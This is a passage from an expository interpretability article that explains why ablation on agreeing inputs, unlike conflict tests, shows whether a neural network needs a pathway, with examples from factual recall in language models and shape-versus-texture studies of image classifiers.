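# Using ablation on agreeing inputs to tell necessary pathways from redundant ones in neural networks

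## Pathways, conflict tests and ablation: the background

Ablation is a way to find out which parts of a neural network a behaviour depends on. The researcher replaces the output of one part with a value meant to carry no information about the current input, runs the rest of the network, and checks whether the answer changes. If the answer stays the same, the part may have had nothing to do with it. But the network may also have been using two internal routes to the same answer, so that removing one has little effect. A single ablation does not distinguish these possibilities.

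Language models are networks trained to predict how a text continues. Given the prompt "The capital of France is Paris. The capital of France is", a competent model continues with "Paris". It can get that word from two *sources*. The prompt contains it, and the weights (the numerical parameters that training sets) also hold the fact, since the model gives the same answer without the first sentence. A *pathway* is a set of components or connections inside the network that carries information from one source to the output. This example has a copying pathway, which starts from the prompt, and a recall pathway, which starts from the weights.

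This prompt is an *agreeing input* because its two sources support the same answer. Changing one word gives "The capital of France is Rome. The capital of France is", which is a *conflict input* because copying now supports "Rome" while recall still supports "Paris". Researchers like conflict inputs because the answer shows which source prevailed. Agreeing inputs are closer to ordinary text, though, since most people who mention the capital of France get it right.

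### The parts of a transformer that matter here

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token position. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. Each layer contains several attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). The attention heads move information from earlier positions to later ones, and the MLP transforms the vector at each position separately.

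Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the vector at a position the residual stream. Every component reads from the stream and adds its output back into it, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the original token vector and everything that earlier components wrote. For layer $\ell$,

$$x^{\ell} = x^{\ell-1} + a^{\ell} + m^{\ell},$$

where $a^{\ell}$ is the summed output of the layer's attention heads and $m^{\ell}$ is the output of its MLP. After the last layer, the network rescales the stream at the final position and converts it into one score per token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and the token with the highest logit is the most probable continuation.

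For the running example only two logits matter. The *margin* is the score for the correct answer minus the score for a named competitor:

$$M = \text{logit}(\text{Paris}) - \text{logit}(\text{Rome}).$$

A positive margin means that the model scores Paris higher than Rome. "Rome" does not occur in the agreeing prompt, but keeping it as the competitor there makes the two prompts comparable. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can also compute a head's direct effect, which is how much the head's own output adds to the margin. The direct effect leaves out any changes the head causes in later components.

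*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traced how GPT-2 and GPT-J, two older open models, recall facts. In early layers, MLPs enrich the vector at the subject's last token (here "France") with many attributes that training associated with the subject. Information about the relation ("the capital of") then reaches the final position. In the upper layers, attention heads at that position use the relation information to read the matching attribute out of the enriched subject vector. These heads often store subject-attribute pairs in their parameters, so "the weights" as a source of the answer include both the heads and the MLPs.

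Copying is simpler. Some attention heads, called induction heads, complete repeated patterns by attending to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current text and raising that token's logit. At the final "is" of the example, such a head attends to the city after the first "is", whichever city that is.

The boundary between the pathways has to be found by experiment, and it can be unclear. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, studied prompts of the form "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by" and found that the heads favouring the true answer worked mainly by lowering the score of the false one in the prompt. A head can therefore favour "Paris" over another answer without supplying "Paris" itself. Pathways can also be cleanly separate, at least when the training task calls for it. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026),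 in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, trained small transformers to copy from the prompt under one cue and to answer from a memorised mapping under another. Direct ablations in six of these models confirmed that the two rules relied on different groups of components.

### Conflict tests, patching and ablation

A *conflict test* uses conflict inputs to see which source moves the output. The running example is modelled on the test in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023). They combined every country with every other country's capital, giving 62,992 prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London" followed by a question about Poland's capital. They computed each head's contribution to the difference between the two cities' logits, picked out a "memory head" and an "in-context head", and scaled those heads up or down, which often switched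 the answer. In the French example, the researcher would scale up the recall heads on the Rome prompt and check whether the margin turns positive.

*Activation patching* replaces a component's activation (its output on a given run) with the one it had on another input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, lay out the steps, which on the example go like this:

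1. Run the model on the Rome prompt and save the outputs of the copying heads at the final position.
2. Run it on the Paris prompt, but overwrite those heads' outputs with the saved ones.
3. Let everything after them compute as usual, and read off the margin.

If the margin falls, those heads carry something that depends on the stated city, because the two prompts differ only in that city. Patching can also run in the other direction, from the Paris prompt into the Rome prompt, and the two directions may give different results.

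*Ablation* also overwrites an activation, but with a value that is supposed to be uninformative, such as zero or the component's average output over many inputs. In the example, the researcher would run the Paris prompt with the copying heads' outputs replaced by such a value and check whether the model still produces "Paris". *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) counts activation patching as one kind of ablation. The difference matters here because an activation saved from the Rome prompt contains evidence for Rome, so inserting it removes support for the right answer and adds support for a wrong one. Ablation requires a *neutral value*, one that favours neither answer. Zero isn't automatically neutral because, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out, it isn't a special value for an activation.

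### Can steer versus is needed

An example with invented numbers shows how the two kinds of experiment can give different results. Suppose that the pathways' contributions to the margin add, that nothing else favours either city, and that recall always contributes +3. Copying contributes +4 when the prompt states Paris and −4 when it states Rome.

| Input | Intervention | Recall | Copying | Margin | Answer |
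|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | none | +3 | −4 | −1 | Rome |
| Conflict | recall doubled | +6 | −4 | +2 | Paris |
| Conflict | copying ablated | +3 | 0 | +3 | Paris |
| Agreeing | none | +3 | +4 | +7 | Paris |
| Agreeing | copying ablated | +3 | 0 | +3 | Paris |
| Agreeing | recall ablated | 0 | +4 | +4 | Paris |
| Agreeing | both ablated | 0 | 0 | 0 | neither |

On the conflict input, intervening on either pathway switches the answer. On the agreeing input, ablating either pathway leaves the answer "Paris" unchanged. These results are consistent because the conflict test shows whether a pathway can change the output, while ablation on agreeing inputs shows whether the output depends on that pathway when nothing opposes it.

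An experiment can use ablation without testing dependence. The third and fifth rows describe the same intervention, but it changes the answer only in the third. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) reports that removing selected heads can push a model towards its memory or towards the prompt, but on conflict inputs this is still steering.

There is an exact version of this gap. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, analyses an idealised network in which component $i$ adds $\beta_i \alpha_i(x)$ to the score on input $x$. Patching the component from a donor input $x_A$ into a receiver $x_B$ changes the receiver's score by

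$$\beta_i\,[\alpha_i(x_A) - \alpha_i(x_B)],$$

while ablating it changes the score by $-\beta_i \alpha_i(x_B)$. So patching measures a contrast between two inputs, and ablation measures a level on one of them. In the table's terms, patching the copying pathway from the Rome prompt into the Paris prompt moves the margin by −4 − 4 = −8, enough to flip the answer to Rome. Ablating it moves the margin by only −4, which is not enough. Khemais proves that neither quantity bounds the other, and constructs pairs of inputs on which every single-component patch flips the decision while no single-component ablation does.

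This happens in a model whose other components don't respond to the ablation. In real transformers, later components can change their outputs after an ablation and make up for part of the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) documents this self-repair across several model families. A small drop after an ablation may therefore mean that a second pathway was active all along, or that one became active only because of the ablation.

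### Necessary, sufficient, redundant

A pathway is *necessary* if removing it alone, on a stated set of inputs, destroys the behaviour. It is *sufficient* if the behaviour survives when the pathway is kept and the alternatives are removed. It is *redundant* if removing it alone changes little because something else supplies the same answer. In the table, each pathway is both sufficient for the answer "Paris" on the agreeing input and redundant. The last row matters for the claim of redundancy because, without it, the ablations would be equally compatible with a third, unknown pathway that produces the answer regardless of what happens to these two.

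Heimersheim and Nanda compare such an arrangement to an OR gate, which is on when at least one of its inputs is on. Switching off one input doesn't change the output if the other stays on. An AND gate needs both inputs, so switching off either one turns the output off. Each input is therefore necessary but not sufficient.

The parts of a network that are necessary for a prediction can differ from the parts that are sufficient for it. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) counted individual MLP units and attention channels in a model with the GPT-2 small architecture. Removing a particular set of thirteen changed the model's answer, but removing thirteen at random did not. Eight were enough to produce the original answer when all other MLP units and attention channels at that position were set to zero.

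All three terms hold only relative to a set of inputs and an outcome measure. For example, ablating the copying pathway on the agreeing input leaves the answer at "Paris", so the pathway is redundant if the measure is accuracy. But the margin drops from 7 to 3. A researcher who reports only accuracy would miss that more than half of the margin of Paris over Rome came from copying, and that a modest additional disturbance might now change the answer.

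The choice of inputs can reverse a finding. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, zeroed the attention block, the MLP or both in each layer of Gemma-2b, a small open model. Nearly every removal made the memorised capital less probable on prompts with no conflict, but more probable when a long, coherent passage argued for a false capital. Prompts that state the truth can also reverse a finding. When Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, turned Ortu and colleagues' conflict prompts into agreeing ones, strengthening the heads that had favoured the true answer made correct answers less common.

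In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) repeated the capitals experiment on 31 models and found that rephrasing the question could change how often a model gave the memorised answer by 80 percentage points or more in the most extreme case. They also asked for facts without stating an answer in the prompt, and the GPT-2 models and Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters recalled none of the book authors in the test. For those models, a prompt that states a book's true author is not an agreeing input, because only the prompt supplies an answer. An ablation test would classify copying as necessary in these models, but only because there was no second pathway to take over.

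### The procedure in outline

The procedure starts with a conflict test, which identifies candidate components for each pathway and shows whether each pathway can move the output. The researcher next builds agreeing inputs and checks that each source can supply the answer by itself. The researcher then chooses exactly what to remove and a neutral value to replace it with, and measures the margin on the same agreeing inputs four times: with the network intact, without the first pathway, without the second, and without both. Repeating the ablations while holding later components at their intact outputs shows how much of the result is due to compensation. Finally, the researcher interprets the ablation results together with those of the conflict test.

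## Why steering the output under conflict does not show that a pathway is needed

Both pathways carry a signal on every conflict input. A conflict test therefore shows how a network responds when a pathway supports the other answer, but not how it responds when the pathway is missing. Networks that respond identically when a pathway supports the other answer can respond very differently when that pathway is removed.

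### Three rules that agree on every intact input

Suppose that pathway A carries a signal $a$ and pathway B carries a signal $b$. A signal is +1 if it supports answer X, −1 if it supports answer Y, and 0 after an ablation. The margin of X over Y is $M$. Three networks combine the signals in different ways:

- Under the additive rule, $M = 2a + 2b$, so each pathway contributes its own share.
- Under the saturating rule, $M = 4\,\text{sign}(a + b)$, where the sign is +1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. One unopposed signal is enough for the full margin.
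- Under the joint rule, $M$ is +4 if both signals are +1, −4 if both are −1, and 0 otherwise.

With both pathways intact, there are four possible combinations:

| $a$ | $b$ | Additive | Saturating | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +4 | +4 | +4 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | −4 | −4 | −4 |

The rules agree everywhere, so no conflict test that leaves both signals on can distinguish them. Activation patching doesn't help either, because patching pathway A from an input with $a = -1$ into an agreeing input with $a = b = +1$ produces the third row, and the margin falls from 4 to 0 under every rule. This correctly shows that A can move the output by 4.

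Ablating A on the same agreeing input gives $a = 0$ and $b = +1$, a combination that the table doesn't contain. Here the rules come apart:

| Rule | Intact | A ablated | A reversed | Loss from removing support | Further loss from adding opposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Saturating | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Joint | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

A is redundant under the saturating rule and necessary under the joint rule. Under the additive rule the answer is still X, but half of the margin has gone. The two losses add up to 4 in every row because

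$$M(+1,+1) - M(-1,+1) = [M(+1,+1) - M(0,+1)] + [M(0,+1) - M(-1,+1)].$$

The left side is the steering effect. Only the first bracket matters for whether the network depends on A, and the steering effect alone doesn't determine that bracket's size.

Ordinary network components can implement all three rules. Two pathways that write directly to the residual stream follow something like the additive rule if nothing later responds to them. An MLP that reads both signals could implement either of the other two.

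In the toy model, a researcher could ablate A on a conflict input with $a = -1$ and $b = +1$ instead of on an agreeing input. Because $b$ has the same strength on both inputs, either ablation leaves $a = 0$ and $b = +1$, and the results match because the margin depends only on $a$ and $b$. A real network, however, also processes the rest of the prompt. If a false statement weakens pathway B, or activates components that do little on agreeing inputs, the two ablations leave the network in different states.

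### Conflict experiments on factual recall

The best-known experiments of this kind date from 2023 and 2024 and used models that are small by current standards. Yu and colleagues worked mainly with Pythia-1.4b, which has 384 attention heads. They used 200 of their world-capitals prompts to choose which heads to scale and to tune the scaling factor $\alpha$. The model had answered half of these prompts with the false city and half with the memorised capital.

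The most successful intervention set $\alpha = -0.7$ for a single memory head. Across all prompts, the share of answers that gave the prompt's city rose from 26% to 86.2%, and the share that gave the memorised capital fell from 43% to 4%.

This is an impressive degree of control, but setting $\alpha$ to −0.7 reverses the head's contribution, whereas setting it to 0 would remove it. A head that had raised the score of the memorised capital now lowers it. In the toy model, this is closer to changing $a$ from +1 to −1 than to changing it to 0.

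Steering in the other direction was harder. Strengthening the memory head raised the share of memorised answers only to 50%, and Yu and colleagues suggest this may be because the MLPs also take part in recall. The effect didn't carry over to CounterFact, a dataset of facts from many domains. Scaling the same head by the same factor there reduced both kinds of answer and produced more invalid ones. The head's weights mostly promote geographical words, which may explain the failure.

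One head strongly influences which capital Pythia-1.4b names when the prompt contains a false one. The experiment does not show whether the model needs that head to complete "The capital of Poland is", or to answer correctly after a sentence that names Warsaw as the capital. In those cases, the memory head could be indispensable, or it could be one of a dozen heads that can each supply the answer.

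Ortu and colleagues did ablate attention heads. They tested GPT-2 small on 10,000 "Redefine" prompts, and the false answer beat the true one on 96% of them. Two heads, head 7 in layer 10 and head 10 in layer 11, accounted for almost 70% of all the contributions that favoured the true answer. Ablating both cut the share of true answers from 4.13% to 0.65%. They also multiplied these two heads' attention weight from the final position to the false answer by five, and the share of true answers rose from 4% to 50%. A similar change to three heads in Pythia-6.9B raised it from 30% to 50%.

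The joint ablation eliminated about five in six of the true answers, but this does not show that GPT-2 needs these heads to recall facts. The heads work mainly by lowering the false answer's score, so ablating them makes the model more likely to copy that answer from the prompt. The prompt "iPhone was developed by" contains no false answer to copy. The ablation result therefore gives little reason to expect GPT-2 to get the developer wrong when given that prompt alone.

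*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied one of these heads, head 7 in layer 10, on ordinary text from a replication of GPT-2's training data. When earlier components predict a word that has already appeared in the text, this head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers the word's score. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier components favour "love", and the head lowers its score, which makes "war" more probable. When McDougall and colleagues deleted everything the head does except this mechanism, 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions remained.

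If the prompt states the truth, the word the model is about to copy is the right answer, and the same mechanism should work against it. This fits what Campregher and colleagues found when they strengthened such heads on agreeing prompts. Because a head can protect the true answer on conflict inputs and undermine it on agreeing ones, ablating it under conflict can give even the wrong sign for its contribution on ordinary prompts.

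Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reproduced the main results of Ortu and colleagues and then varied the set-up. The original study meant to include only facts that the model could complete correctly without the false statement, but Dotsinski and colleagues found that GPT-2 small ranked the true answer first on only 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts, compared with 9,137 for Pythia-6.9B. On almost half of the GPT-2 prompts, therefore, recall competed with copying weakly, if at all, and a false answer on those prompts is weak evidence about what the model does when the two conflict.

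After filtering the prompts, Dotsinski and colleagues changed the opening word or turned the repeated sentence into a question, such as "What company developed iPhone?". The table gives the share of true answers, counting only answers that were either the true or the false one, before and after they strengthened the same two GPT-2 heads fivefold. They call this an ablation, although it does the opposite of removing the heads.

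| Prompt for GPT-2 small | Intact | Heads strengthened |
|---|---|---|
| "Redefine", sentence repeated | 4.98% | 46.15% |
| "Review", sentence repeated | 1.90% | 30.83% |
| "Validate", sentence repeated | 6.28% | 50.16% |
| "Redefine", followed by a question | 49.8% | 94.02% |

Asking a question increased the share of true answers about as much as strengthening the heads did. The 94% in the last row is also less impressive than it looks, because more than 1,300 of the 4,329 prompts now produced an answer that was neither true nor false in the intended sense. That makes sense if the heads suppress the copied answer without supplying another.

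The result was also much weaker in a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. Switching off the head that most favoured the false answer had only a mild effect, as did strengthening the two heads that most favoured the true one. These interventions raised the share of true answers from 15% to 22%. Dotsinski and colleagues couldn't determine whether larger models spread the computation over more heads or whether their method failed to find the relevant heads.

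The researchers also found that more than half of the original GPT-2 prompts were about cars or computers, and most of these asked which company makes a product. The product's name often begins with the company's name, as in "Honda Aviator". The prompt then contains the true answer as well as the false one, so the test may partly compare copying one answer with copying the other, rather than copying with recall. When the researchers split the prompts by domain, strengthening the heads made the true answer win in only three domains: cars, computers, and the internet and telecoms. In the others, the false answer still won most of the time.

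Fouilhé and colleagues also found that the output depends on phrasing. Qwen3-14B never gave the memorised capital in Yu and colleagues' question format, but gave it on 95% of prompts when the final sentence began with "Of course". Neither figure is a reliable measure of how much recall contributes when the prompt and the model's memory agree.

### Components that matter mainly under conflict

The shortcut in the toy model assumes that a conflict changes only the signals. This assumption may not hold in real networks, for several reasons.

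A model's internal state differs between conflict and agreeing inputs. Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, gave Llama3-8B questions together with evidence that either supported or contradicted its memorised answer. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier on the model's activations, to distinguish the two cases. The probe did no better than chance in the early layers and reached about 90% accuracy around the fourteenth. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) covers more types of conflict and reports an AUC above 0.85 for most of them in the middle to late layers, where AUC is the chance that the classifier ranks a random conflict input above a random input without one.

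These results are only correlational. A probe can detect information that the model never uses, and a passage with a swapped name may read oddly for reasons unrelated to the model's memory. The results do show that the network contains information that later components could use.

In *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026) provide causal evidence that the recall pathway itself can change strength. They gave vision-language models, which take both images and text, a false written statement about a person, building or artwork. The prompt then either named the subject or showed a picture of it. They kept only cases in which the model could identify the subject and recall the fact when there was no conflict. Results for named and pictured subjects could differ greatly. When asked which country a building was in, Gemma-3-12B gave the memorised answer 2% of the time for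 named buildings and 83% for pictured ones.

They then ablated the MLPs in five consecutive layers at the positions of the subject, where recall normally begins. This moved the models strongly towards the false statement for pictured subjects, but much less for named ones. Earlier work, which Paraselli and colleagues cite, had found that these MLPs promote the right fact for both kinds of subject when there is no conflict. The weaker effect for named subjects therefore may not mean that the MLPs matter little for recalling facts about them.

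A further experiment explained the discrepancy. When the researchers blocked attention from the subject's positions to the false statement, the models shifted sharply towards the memorised answer for named subjects. Most of this shift disappeared when they repeated the experiment with the MLPs frozen at their outputs from the intact run. Attention to the false statement had therefore been weakening the MLPs' contribution to recall. In the toy model's terms, the conflict had reduced $b$ before any ablation, so ablating the recall MLPs on those prompts would underestimate what they do when the prompt contains no statement. Every statement in the benchmark was false, so it can't show whether a true statement would also weaken recall.

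A component's role can also change from one conflict to another. Li and colleagues gave Gemma-2b prompts in which a single sentence contradicted the model's memory, and picked the four heads whose individual removal most increased the probability of the prompt's answer. When a longer, coherent passage made the same false claim, two of those heads had the opposite effect when removed, and for one of them the change in probability went from +0.13 to −0.17. Interventions also interfered with one another. On the coherent passages, combining the three that worked best individually raised the probability of the memorised answer from 0.03 to 0.24, but combining the best ten raised it only to 0.14. If a head's role can change between a short false statement and a long one, there's little reason to assume that it stays the same when the statement is true.

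In the Stroop task, a psychological test, people name the ink colour of a printed colour word. This is harder if the ink and the word differ, as when "red" is printed in blue. The ink and the word are two sources for an answer, so an incongruent trial, in which they differ, is a conflict input, and a congruent trial is an agreeing one. Hu (2025), in *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models*, gave 13 models a version of the task in which each image contained two such words and the models were told to name both ink colours. In 12 of the models, the correct colour for an incongruent second word was more probable if the first word had also been incongruent. People show the same pattern, which psychologists call conflict adaptation.

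Hu then looked inside one model, InternVL 3.5 4B, with transcoders, which are auxiliary networks that break a model's computations down into many separate features. A group of features in layers 24 and 25 was more active on a second incongruent word in a row than on an incongruent word that followed a congruent one. Setting these features to zero had the following effects on the second word:

| First word | Second word | Errors, intact | Errors, features ablated |
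|---|---|---|---|
| Congruent | Incongruent | 17.5% | 59.2% |
| Incongruent | Incongruent | 2.5% | 20.8% |
| Either | Congruent | little change after ablation | little change after ablation |

The model can evidently name colours without these features on congruent trials, but a researcher who had run only the incongruent trials would have concluded that it relies heavily on them.

This has two possible explanations. The features may belong to a mechanism that resolves conflicts and has nothing to do when ink and word agree. Or they may be part of the ordinary route from ink to answer, in which case ablating them would cause few errors on agreeing inputs, because a model that falls back on the word still gives the right colour. The error rates don't distinguish these explanations, and the margin on agreeing inputs would be more informative. Under either explanation, the effect of the ablation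 on conflict inputs is a poor estimate of its effect on agreeing inputs.

Some of the errors may reflect general damage to the model, because the ablated features are active in many different contexts and have no clear interpretation, and after the ablation the model sometimes repeated the word "ink" where the second colour should have been. Another reason for caution is that Hu used transcoders from the underlying language model, whose weights changed when its developers turned it into a vision-language model.

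### What conflict tests do establish

A defender of conflict tests can reply that agreeing inputs have a worse problem. When a prompt states that the capital of France is Paris and the model answers "Paris", the model could have copied the answer, recalled it, or combined the two. More examples like this can't show which source the model used, because the prompt and the model's memory always agree, whereas they differ on conflict inputs.

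Conflict tests also show that a pathway has causal power, which ablation on agreeing inputs may fail to do. Consider a fourth network that ignores pathway A and computes $M = 4b$. On the agreeing input its margin is 4, and it stays at 4 when the researcher ablates A. The saturating rule gives the same two margins, even though A is a working backup under that rule and does nothing in the fourth network. Reversing A's signal distinguishes the two networks, since the margin falls to 0 under the saturating rule and stays at 4 in the network that ignores A. A claim that a pathway is redundant therefore relies on a conflict test or other evidence that the pathway can supply the answer.

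Conflict tests can also measure the relative strength of the sources. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports that models follow a contradicting context less often when the fact is better known. A Llama model followed the context 84.6% of the time for the facts it held with the least certainty and 53.8% of the time for those it held with the most. Someone who wants a model to resist false claims in a prompt, or to accept a correction to an outdated fact, also needs to know what happens when the sources disagree. An intervention that steers the answer in such cases is useful whether or not the model depends on the same component elsewhere.

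The objection is only to inferring that a model needs a pathway because the pathway can change the answer. That inference isn't limited to language models. Researchers who study image classifiers also use conflicting cues to separate shape from texture, by giving an image of one object the surface of another.

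## Shape and texture in image classifiers: a case where conflict and removal tests disagreed

An ordinary photograph of a cat contains several clues, including the animal's outline and the texture of its fur. Both support the answer "cat", so the photograph is an agreeing input whose sources are shape and texture. Researchers have used conflict tests and removal tests to find out whether shape or texture matters more to image classifiers, and the two kinds of test have led to opposite conclusions.

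Most of this work concerns convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which apply small filters across an image and combine the results over many layers. The networks were trained on ImageNet, a large set of photographs sorted into 1,000 labeled classes.

### A conflict test that texture won

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) began by removing cues. They asked four CNNs and a group of volunteers to sort pictures into 16 everyday categories. All the original photographs were ones the networks could recognise. The networks did much worse than people on black silhouettes, and the gap was wider still on edge drawings. This could mean that CNNs need texture, or that they cope badly with any picture unlike the ones they learned from. The researchers then used conflict images to avoid this problem.

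They made these images with style transfer, which gives one image the texture of another while keeping the first image's layout. One example has the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant, and ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer CNN, labelled it "Indian elephant" with a probability of 63.9%. The full set had 1,280 images, five for every pairing of a shape category with a texture category. In 80 of them the two categories were the same, as when a bicycle had a bicycle texture. The researchers left these 80 agreeing inputs out of the analysis.

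They measured preference as

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}} + n_{\text{texture}}},$$

where $n_{\text{shape}}$ is the number of answers that match the shape's category and $n_{\text{texture}}$ is the number that match the texture's. Answers that match neither don't count. ResNet-50 scored 22.1%, and the other three networks scored between 17.2% and 42.9%. People scored 95.9%, and they still leaned clearly towards shape when the instructions told them to ignore it and report the texture.

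The preference for texture isn't built into the architecture. When Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet in which every photograph had the style of a randomly chosen painting, its shape bias rose to 81%.

They concluded that machine recognition "overly relies on object textures". This goes further than the score, which comes only from conflict images. They also had some evidence about ordinary photographs. A variant of ResNet-50 that can only use patches of 9 × 9 pixels had the right class among its top five guesses for 70% of ImageNet images, compared with 92.9% for the standard network. So local detail is often enough to classify a photograph. But the variant couldn't use overall shape, and its success doesn't show that a standard ResNet-50 would fail without texture.

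### Removing cues from ordinary photographs

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, tested this by suppressing one cue at a time in ordinary photographs and measuring how much accuracy was left. They used 50 images from each of 16 categories and four main alterations:

- To suppress global shape, they cut the image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces.
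- To suppress local shape, such as the contours of an ear or a wheel, they did the same with a 6 × 6 grid.
- To suppress texture, they applied a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but largely preserves edges.
- To suppress colour, they converted the image to greyscale.

Twenty people and twelve networks classified the altered images. The people saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose from a list of written category names. Geirhos and colleagues had used silhouette icons instead, and Burgert and colleagues suspected that these had nudged people towards classifying by shape.

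The table shows accuracy on the altered images as a percentage of accuracy on the originals. ConvNeXtV2 is a more recent CNN. CLIP ViT is a vision transformer trained on images paired with text. Vision transformers divide an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens.

| Classifier | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Colour suppressed |
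|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| CLIP ViT | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

ResNet-50 did fairly well after smoothing and badly after shuffling. If it depended mainly on texture, the reverse should have happened, because shuffling leaves the texture inside each piece untouched. Burgert and colleagues concluded that CNNs depend mostly on local shape, and that modern training can greatly reduce this dependence. They also suggested that the earlier conflict test had counted reliance on local shape as reliance on texture.

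Part of the disagreement is therefore about how to define texture. Geirhos and colleagues counted a picture of many bottles side by side as a bottle texture, although each bottle has a shape. A network that detects bottle necks would be responding to texture under their definition and to local shape under Burgert and colleagues' definition.

Across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, ResNet-50 kept on average 24% of its accuracy without local shape and 62% without texture. Local shape mattered more than texture for 88% of the classes. The method can also detect dependence on texture. Smoothing caused large losses on aerial and satellite images, where a class may be a type of field or a residential area.

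After smoothing, shape could have compensated for the missing texture. Burgert and colleagues also tested a ResNet-50, fine-tuned on several photographic datasets, with two cues suppressed at a time. It did best when only shape remained, worse when only texture remained, and very badly when only colour remained. The network still classified some images correctly using texture without shape, so it did use texture.

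Besides disrupting shape, shuffling creates artificial seams between the pieces. As a control, the researchers drew the seams from an 8 × 8 shuffle onto the unshuffled image. ResNet-50 with basic training scored 54% with the seams alone and 7% with the shuffle, so rearrangement itself clearly lowered the score. With modern training, the scores were 55% and 34%, so most of the loss occurred without any rearrangement. However, the seams also interrupt some contours, so this control doesn't fully isolate their effect from that of disrupting shape.

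### How strong are the cues in a conflict image?

Style transfer spreads the texture over the whole picture, including the background, while the shape occupies only part of it. Wolff and Wolff (2022) argued in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* that this gives texture an unfair advantage. When they masked the textured background, the shape bias of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 rose from 21% to 66%, with no change to the network.

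Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in each of the original images. People identified 78% of the shapes but only 42% of the textures, and often disagreed with one another about the textures. Some of the human preference for shape may therefore come from textures that people can't recognise.

The texture cues also contain shape. Networks tended to recognise the same classes from textures as from silhouettes or edge drawings, which contain almost no texture. This supports the suspicion that some "texture" answers in the conflict test were responses to local shape.

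Kim and colleagues also criticised the scoring rule. A network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has the same shape bias as one that gets 80% and 20% right. The score also depends on which answers the network may give. When the CNNs could choose from all ImageNet classes, they named, on average, the shape on 4% of the conflict images and the texture on 21%. Restricting the answers to the benchmark's categories raised these figures to 20% and 30%. These averages give a shape bias of 16% with all classes and 40% with the restricted list.

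They built a replacement dataset that presents the cues separately, as contour drawings and as rearranged patches from inside an object. They chose ten classes with a distinctive shape and ten with a distinctive texture, and gave a network partial credit when the right class was near the top of its ranking. ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49 on this dataset and 0.77 on the original conflict images, where 0.5 means no preference. The lower figure applies only to classes the researchers selected for their clear cues. Because each cue appears by itself, the new test comes closer to measuring whether a cue is sufficient than which cue determines the network's answer when the two conflict, or which one the network needs.

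### How much does each suppression remove?

The removal test also has a calibration problem, because its alterations suppress shape more than texture. Burgert and colleagues measured how much fine detail (texture) and edge structure (shape) remained after each alteration, on a scale where the original image scores 1. The smoothing filter left a texture score of 0.52, and the 6 × 6 shuffle left a shape score of 0.18. If each cue's contribution to the margin fell in proportion to its score, suppressing shape would reduce the margin more than suppressing texture, even in a network where texture contributed 1.7 times as much as shape.

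However, the scores don't measure information about the class. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* that moving an image five pixels sideways sharply lowers its shape scores but leaves the object just as recognisable. They propose a common scale based on how well simple image features separate the classes.

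Their method describes each image by the strength of its patterns at different scales and locations, and uses the unaltered images to find the combinations of these features that best distinguish the 16 categories. It then computes

$$J = \frac{\text{scatter between categories}}{\text{scatter within categories}}$$

for the original images and for each altered set. The Semantic Degradation Index is

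$$\text{SDI} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{altered}}}{J_{\text{original}}}.$$

An SDI of 0 means the alteration left the categories as separable as before, and higher values mean it removed more of the separation. Jiang and colleagues varied the strength of a blur, which suppresses texture, and of a warping distortion, which suppresses shape. They compared accuracy at similar SDI values. All five CNNs they tested lost more accuracy under blur than under distortion, which suggests that the networks depend more on texture than on shape.

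Calibration doesn't fully explain why this differs from the earlier result. Jiang and colleagues also report accuracy at one fixed setting of each alteration, without matching, and four of the five CNNs already lost more under blur. The choice of alterations probably matters a great deal. ConvNeXt, an earlier version of ConvNeXtV2, appears in both studies:

| Study | Texture suppressed | Shape suppressed |
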